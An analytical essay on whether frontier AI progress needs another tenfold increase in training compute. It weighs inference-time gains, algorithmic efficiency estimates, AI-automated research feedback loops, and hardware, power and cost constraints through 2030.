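Some benchmark gains require no additional training. Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's Astra 43 points on its Intelligence Index at the lowest reasoning effort and 57 at the highest. Both scores come from the same trained model, and only the compute used for each answer differs.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are a more striking example. Business Standard reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard test, which removes its reasoning after every move in a puzzle, and 99.9 per cent in a setup that let it keep that reasoning. The additional 37 points therefore don't measure the value of a larger training run, although a weaker model might not have made such good use of the reasoning it kept.

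Longer reasoning cannot explain all of Astra's progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out its reasoning. Astra answered at least 98 per cent of the questions correctly on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. Astra did especially well on problems that require several steps in sequence. Better training could explain these results. If Astra is looped, it also does more sequential work on every token, so a new design may have contributed as much as additional training compute.

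Astra also uses less reasoning per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at the highest effort it wrote about 27,000 tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1 at the same score. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. These results fit tmychow's argument, made after GPT-4.5, that once customers use long reasoning on everything, it becomes cheaper to train a larger model that needs fewer tokens per answer.

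Companies have a reason to make larger training runs even if smaller models could do the same work, because a developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models added about 1 per cent to the cost of training and needed about 30 times as much inference compute to reach their best scores. If a model needs that much inference compute, it might be capable of transformative work but too expensive to do much of it. A tenfold larger training run could make that work affordable without adding new abilities.

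### The MMLU-Pro extrapolation

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, to estimate how much training compute AGI would require. He treated a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for AGI and estimated that reaching it would take about 10^25 FLOP, while 95 per cent would take 5.6×10^25. He calculated that beyond 10^27 FLOP, another tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point, and concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to AGI.

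His figures for AGI are far below the compute that developers already use. GPT-4 took about twice his estimate for a score of 90 per cent, and Astra took about 100 times as much as that estimate. Tech Jack Solutions already lists Gemini 3 Pro at 90.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 89.9. Few people would say that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was AGI, so a score of 90 per cent is evidently not a good stand-in for AGI.

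The flattening of the curve is no better as evidence of a limit. Nobody can score more than 100 per cent on a test, so any model that keeps improving will eventually gain fewer points. Epoch AI's mathematics index avoids this problem with a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability has no upper limit. For a typical question with a = 1, going from 90 to 95 per cent takes the same increase in ability as going from 50 to 68 per cent, though the first gain is less than a third as large in percentage points. Adding harder questions would make further progress visible again. This happened after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index record rose by more than 9 points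 in the next seven months, while the best MMLU-Pro scores had almost no room left to rise.

Shukla's curve has other weaknesses. He chose an S-shaped function, which flattens by design, and anchored it to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. They came from different companies more than a year apart, so the curve counts any gains from better data and methods as gains from compute. He also used the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues for the effect of compute, but in their formula it describes the effect of adding parameters. The exponent for compute is less than half as large. Each tenfold increase in compute may still bring smaller gains than the last, as he argues, but MMLU-Pro scores can't establish that.

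### The same model at two scales

To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would train two models of the same design on text from the same sources, one with ten times the compute of the other. They would then give both models the same later training and the same number of tokens for reasoning. They would test the models before and after the later training, because it can hide or enlarge a difference. AI companies do something similar with small models when they plan a large run, but nobody has published such a comparison at Astra's scale.

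Families of open models come closest to isolating the effect of training compute, because a developer that releases several sizes at once usually trains them with similar methods. If every model in a family was trained on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, and comparing the models' scores on Epoch AI's index shows how much each tenfold increase in compute raised the score.

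| Family | Parameters | Increase in compute | Gain on the index | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 to 3 billion | 6 times | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 to 32 billion | 10.7 times | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | 10 times | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 billion | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 4.6 |

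In both families with three sizes, the gain per tenfold increase falls by more than half as the models grow. Part of the fall may come from comparing models that have seen the same amount of text, because this leaves the small ones short of parameters and adding more helps them more than usual. The last row is also very uncertain, because the 90 per cent intervals for the two models overlap.

Between April and December 2024, Meta released three 70-billion-parameter models, and their scores rose from 122.6 to 127.4. Better training raised scores more in less than eight months, with no change in model size, than making the model almost six times larger did. This also weakens tmychow's assumption that methods barely changed within the Llama 3 family.

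The two comparisons most relevant to today's models are the step from 70 to 405 billion parameters, which gained 4.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which gained 11.4. At those rates, 45 times more compute would account for 8 to 19 of the 36 or more points between GPT-4 and Astra, and the next tenfold increase would bring as much progress as the industry has recently made in four to ten months. Both rates come from runs far smaller than Astra's, and neither includes any extra benefit RL may get from a larger pretrained model.

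## Whether better algorithms can replace the next tenfold increase

Over eight months, better training raised the score of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model more than making the model almost six times larger did. If gains like that continue, a training run of 10^27 FLOP could eventually do what would take 10^28 FLOP today, and developers would not need the extra hardware. Whether they can count on this depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves and whether it would keep improving if training runs stopped growing.

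### How to measure algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by f, the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Better training data also counts towards f, because it lets a model reach the same score with less compute.

AI companies can measure f by training small models with both methods. Outsiders have to infer it from released models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a single formula relating performance, compute and release date across many models.

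Both approaches have little data to work with. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a trend may depend on two or three models. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold in a year.

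The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Ho and different colleagues estimated that it falls about sixfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold across families of models. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, because he also counts improvements in the later stages of training.

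The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher fitted trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated algorithmic progress at 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged them.

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, the time that algorithms take to match a tenfold increase in hardware is:

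months = 12 / log10(g)

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time to match ten times more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 25 months (7 to 68) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (2 to 50) | 15 months (7 to 40) |
| Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60 times | 7 months |

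Even the slowest of these central estimates implies that algorithmic progress matches the effect of a tenfold hardware increase in about two years. But the ranges are wide, and the real uncertainty may be wider. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

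*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points to three sources that agree on an algorithmic gain of three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and the algorithmic part was about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

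*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines a 4.5-fold annual increase in training compute with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together increase effective compute more than tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for nearly 60 per cent of that growth and algorithms for the rest. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still triple every year. But there are good reasons to doubt that algorithms would keep improving that fast.

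### Copying an old level and reaching a new one

Scher's estimate is for catching up, which means matching performance that someone else has already reached, but with less compute. Replacing the next tenfold increase would instead require using the same amount of compute to build a better model than any that exists.

Catching up is often easier because developers can use the better model. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. But someone had to train the larger model first. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to match the best existing model but does not produce a better one. Rivals also benefit from knowing that a result is possible, and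 sometimes from knowing how the leader achieved it.

Developers today have no 10^28 FLOP model to learn from, so Scher's 7 to 10 months is better read as the time a company with a tenth of the compute might take to copy such a model after someone else had built it. This matters for competition and for the spread of dangerous abilities, but someone would still have to do the larger run first.

Nobody can measure progress at the frontier as directly. To know how much compute 2023's methods would have needed to match Astra, someone would have had to scale them up enormously in 2023. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate. Scher notes that frontier progress could in some respects be worth more than catching up, because even a modest improvement in algorithms may replace a great deal of compute if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns.

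Scher's own estimates also vary widely, from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year across different levels of a composite benchmark score. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had produced the high average. Scher removed them and still got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median. The commenter accepted this but objected that the results varied too widely to be reliable and were sensitive to choices that should not matter much. The commenter also thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have reasoning training. Such models offset some of their savings in training compute by using more compute at inference.

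The two nevertheless expected similar results. The commenter predicted that the training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall about 13-fold within a year. Scher forecast 20-fold catch-up progress, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. So a rate above tenfold is quite plausible for catching up, but the case for it at the frontier is much weaker.

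### Where the gains came from

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations were responsible. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same prediction error.

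Most of these components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. If the separate gains had multiplied, a modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and sparse networks, and the total gain was still less than a factor of 100.

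To explain the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how fast their errors fell as compute grew. The transformers' errors fell faster, so their advantage increased with scale. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the reducible error of an LSTM is proportional to C^−b and that of a transformer to C^−a, with a larger than b. The transformer's gain in efficiency is then:

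f ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b were two-thirds of a, for example, f would grow with the cube root of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would roughly double the transformer's advantage, even with no new algorithms.

In experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much training compute as transformers to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, by 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers had reduced the compute needed for a typical notable model, of about 10^22 FLOP, by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Developers had been following advice from 2020 that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on, which wasted more compute as budgets grew, until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the mistake in 2022. All the gains that did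 not depend on scale together added only a factor of 2.6.

Together these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, algorithmic progress would take about three years to match a tenfold increase in hardware. The two innovations that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and better data or innovations that the experiments left out may explain the difference.

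Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a larger sparse transformer each year without changing its design. The models' algorithmic efficiency seems to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63 per cent would expect future compute savings that no developer with a modern transformer could obtain.

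These conclusions depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. But the study stops in 2023 and does not cover reinforcement learning or the reasoning models that followed.

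### If training compute stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress too. If the largest runs stayed at 10^27 FLOP, the designs that developers already use would stop gaining efficiency from scale, and only new ideas could raise it. Improvements that did not depend on scale raised efficiency by a factor of 2.6 in about 11 years. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take more than 25 years.

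That figure is almost certainly too pessimistic, because developers would still have a great deal of compute if training compute stopped growing at 10^27 FLOP. If someone found a design whose error fell faster with scale, developers could use it at 10^27 FLOP immediately and get the full gain. Such a design would be hard to recognise, though, because a method that works best at large scale may look mediocre in a small test.

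Better data is another way to improve models, and it may depend less on scale. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ a million-fold in efficiency. He notes that their designs are fairly similar and thinks much of the difference comes from data. Companies now filter their text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and pay for practice tasks that teach the skills they want. He also observes that models improved during 2025 while training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if efficiency gains come mainly from scale.

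The appendix to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, includes a formula for the opposite extreme, in which A is the quality of algorithms, T is training compute and C here stands for capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until training compute grows. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would then add nothing by itself, while ten times more compute would raise capability a hundredfold if the algorithms to use it already existed. Cunningham and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not an estimate. The evidence from 2025 suggests that developers have not reached that point, so one further tenfold gain at 10^27 FLOP seems achievable. It would probably take longer than the historical rates imply, because developers achieved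 those rates while their training runs were growing.

### The software feedback loop

AI could speed up the search for better algorithms by doing the research itself. Better algorithms would make the AI systems doing this research more capable, or let more of them run on the same chips, and those systems would then find further improvements. If this feedback loop were strong enough, better algorithms could replace the next tenfold increase in hardware and perhaps several more.

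The main objection is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a laboratory had ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be left waiting for results. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will increase its compute per researcher by σ per cent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula:

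F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour by people and AI, and γ is the weight given to compute. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and more labour can raise research effort without limit. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

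#### Ten times more labour with the same compute

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of compute and one of labour, weights them equally, and then uses AI to multiply its labour by ten. Research effort starts at 1. With a high elasticity of 2, it rises to:

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

With a low elasticity of 0.5, it rises to:

F = 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

The next table adds other elasticities. Its last column assumes that algorithms would otherwise take 25 months to match a tenfold hardware increase, that progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, and that ideas do not get harder to find.

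| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with ten times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour | Months to match ten times more hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit | 5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit | 6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 23 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double research effort, and with an elasticity of 0.1 they would barely increase it.

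#### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies used far more compute per employee. The size of this response gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

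They then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. This version counts the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of its frontier run. Frontier runs grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

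The data are too limited to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no history of research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This would do no harm if the true ratio was constant at a different value. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong because the assumption fixes the number of those experiments a company could run.

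The assumed ratio also conflicts with an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The high estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold that separates substitutes from complements.

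#### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Even if compute and labour are good substitutes, the loop could fade because ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms. The exponent φ measures how much existing algorithms help or hinder further discoveries, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a limit, and growth becomes explosive only when φ alone exceeds 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

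Economists often combine the two exponents into the return to research, λ/(1−φ), which must exceed 1 for an explosion when labour can replace compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Ho thinks many such estimates are biased downward by assuming that efficiency grows only threefold a year, and upward by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. He expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something like a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year.

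Some newer models leave out shortages of training and experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour and treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, but it explicitly excludes these shortages. A favourable result from it would therefore not show that laboratories can do without more hardware.

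Cunningham and colleagues took a route that does not require a value for σ. In their model, the loop sustains an acceleration without more hardware or people if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. They estimated the effect of efficiency on capability from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The condition then holds if each additional index point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

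They estimate that each additional point actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold for a self-sustaining loop would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

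This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent and the loop would already sustain itself. Smaller gains from compute would raise the threshold. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 index points higher than GPT-4 with ten times more compute, which would put the threshold at about 20 per cent. The largest Llama 3.1 models gained at a rate of only 4.6 points per tenfold increase, which would put it at about 50 per cent. The relationship that Cunningham and colleagues used may overstate the effect of compute, since newer models usually have better methods as well as more compute.

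The fourfold gain also probably overstates the effect on research as a whole. If the gain applies only to labour and compute stays fixed, the formula with equal weights gives a 2.25-fold increase in research effort at an elasticity of 2 and a 1.6-fold increase at 0.5. These increases equal only 5 and 3 per cent per index point, respectively.

#### What laboratories report about AI-led research

Cunningham and colleagues collected the companies' own figures for 2026, which show rapid growth in the use of AI for research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run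 AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these numbers measures how much faster algorithms improve. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure covers only its spending on AI programmers. The fourfold productivity gain is self-reported, and a broader survey by METR found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. More concretely, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 to 8 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. This supports the view that AI has made programmers more productive, but programming is only one part of research.

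AI also helps some kinds of research more than others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that part free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall well short of the tenfold saving needed to replace the next increase in hardware.

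If research does require experiments near the size of the largest models, companies could also use new hardware to find better algorithms. A company that gets ten times more compute and makes its largest training run ten times larger can do no more of these experiments than before. If it instead keeps that run at 10^27 FLOP and gives the extra compute to its researchers, it can do at least ten times as many.

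## How soon ten times more training compute can be had

A company needs new hardware whether it wants a larger run or more experiments. The longer that hardware takes to get, the more it matters whether the next tenfold increase is necessary. If developers can reach 10^28 FLOP within 18 months anyway, needing that much compute delays transformative AI by 18 months at most, but the delay could be much longer if reaching it takes seven years.

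When the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes:

years = 1 / log10(g)

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* (2025) suggested that developers might continue fivefold annual growth for another year or two. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculated that the hardware behind the largest runs grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Once spending stops rising, he expects only 1.4-fold growth a year, from cheaper hardware. The training compute estimates for GPT-4 and Astra, released three and a half years apart, imply about threefold growth a year.

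| Growth per year | Basis | Time for a tenfold increase | Date, counting from Astra's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Epoch AI's short-term rate | 1.4 years | early 2028 |
| 3.55 times | Nesov's hardware trend | 1.8 years | mid-2028 |
| 3 times | GPT-4 to Astra | 2.1 years | late 2028 |
| 1.4 times | Cheaper hardware alone | 6.8 years | mid-2033 |

Better algorithms would partly offset a hardware delay. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows tenfold in about 10 months at the fastest rate of hardware growth and about 19 months at the slowest. But if slower hardware growth also reduced algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the slowest case would take about 37 months.

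### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

Nesov argues that spending cannot keep growing at this decade's pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. His compute estimates assume that a training run lasts three and a half months and achieves 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Compute of one run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, the chips before the H100 | | 2×10^25 |
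| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3×10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs | $22–28 billion | 4×10^27 |
| 2028 | Projection | $140 billion | 5×10^28 |
| 2030 | Projection | $770 billion | |

Between 2024 and 2026, the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year while compute per dollar grew only 1.4-fold, so most of the growth in compute came from spending. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 barely plausible and a $770 billion system in 2030 probably impossible without a transformative product. If AI remains only mildly useful to everyone, he expects the winning companies to earn roughly what today's technology giants do, on the order of $100 billion a year. Replacing part of the world's labour could bring in far more. Without a transformative product, repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

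Commenters on the post thought he had overstated the slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins will probably shrink, which would make the same hardware much cheaper. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would save less than three of the 22 years. Another based a forecast on chip production instead of spending and expected growth of about 1.55-fold a year, which Nesov accepted as roughly plausible until 2045. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes a little over five years.

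The slowdown could also be sharper. Chips improve partly because manufacturers spend more on research each year, so if spending on AI chips levelled off, hardware might stop getting cheaper at the usual rate. Nesov agreed that this was possible but doubted that spending would level off completely, because AI would still be spreading through the economy. He does not particularly expect the slowdown, since it would happen only if no transformative advance came first.

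#### What companies have built so far

The 2024 figure fits Colossus, the cluster of more than 100,000 H100s on which xAI trained Grok 3. For 2026, Nesov had in mind OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle had delivered six of the site's eight buildings by September, with a capacity of 618 megawatts by Epoch AI's conversion. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, but Oracle has not confirmed this.

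The figures from Nesov and Infobae imply that each GPU needs 2 to 3 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the six buildings could run about 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs. All eight could run 275,000 to 410,000 if they are similar in size, so the finished site might barely reach the lower end of Nesov's forecast.

The largest training run of 2026, Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs and nearly 10^27 FLOP. Both numbers are about a quarter of what he thought this hardware would allow. This does not yet refute his forecast. Models trained on the hardware of 2024 came out in early 2025, so a run that uses most of Abilene would probably produce a model in 2027.

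When Nesov made the projection, he already doubted that a single company would have 5-gigawatt sites by 2028, because there was too little talk of them. He thought 2 gigawatts more likely, which would reduce the largest run from 5×10^28 to 2×10^28 FLOP. He gives the lower figure in his later post on model size.

Even the lower figure is twice what the next tenfold increase requires. Even if spending stopped growing now, developers would not have to wait 6.8 years, because the 400,000 GPUs Huang has announced could reach 10^28 FLOP in a long enough run. Nesov's slowdown would therefore delay the tenfold increase after that more than the next one. If runs reached 2×10^28 FLOP in 2028 and then grew 1.4-fold a year, they would not reach 10^29 FLOP until about 2033.

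### Epoch AI's limits to 2030

Besides money, a large training run needs electricity, chips, data and fast communication between the chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest run that each would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
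| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delay between chips | | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

The central estimate was 2×10^29 FLOP, with power likely to run short first and chips second. If training compute grew fourfold each year, as the study assumed, runs would grow from Astra's total to this figure by about mid-2030. At the slower growth rate seen from GPT-4 to Astra, this would take about a year longer.

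Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each GPU needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that gain, and runs would last three times as long. Power demand would then rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts. Such a run would probably need more than one site.

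The last constraint is the delay in communication between chips. A model learns in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can begin. Processing more text per step reduces the number of steps, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model less. This limits how much training fits into a few months, however many chips a developer buys. Even the lowest estimate of that limit is 300 times the size of a 10^28 FLOP run.

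The estimate for data now looks optimistic. Epoch AI assumed the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Nesov cites later research that found sparse models need three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense ones. He thinks the best ratio for a very sparse model could be 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^28 FLOP would use about 630 trillion tokens, more than three times the Chinchilla figure. The datasets that Meta and Alibaba disclosed for their 2025 models contain about 40 trillion tokens, so the run would need about 16 passes over a dataset of that size, by which point further repetition adds almost nothing. A developer could use a less sparse model or spend more of the compute on reinforcement learning, but pretraining alone might make poor use of the full tenfold increase.

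All of Epoch AI's ranges allow for a training run of 10^28 FLOP by 2030. The most restrictive range, for power at a single campus, starts at 10^28 FLOP for a 1-gigawatt site. Abilene is already at more than half a gigawatt.

### Why larger increases take longer

Epoch AI expects investors to pay for one tenfold increase at a time, though in theory they could pay for several at once. A developer would build a larger cluster, release a product and see what it earns before raising money for the next cluster. Each increase also takes longer than the last, because larger purchases face constraints that smaller ones don't.

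| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

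Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time, which runs from planning the project to deploying the model. Epoch AI admits that the starting point is vague. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

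The rule is uncertain, since elsewhere in the same article Epoch AI gives the added time as eight months and says it could be only four. Some projects go much faster than the table suggests. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. The delay also depends on investors waiting for results. Companies that commit money years ahead, as several have, can plan the next site before the current one earns anything.

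At Nesov's price of about $55,000 per Blackwell GPU, the million GPUs needed for 10^28 FLOP in 116 days would cost $55 billion. Using 400,000 GPUs for longer, or with 8-bit arithmetic, would reduce this to $22 billion. The next tenfold increase therefore mostly requires very large data centres, which take two to three years to build. Construction at Abilene began in 2024. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars at today's prices and probably require new chip factories.

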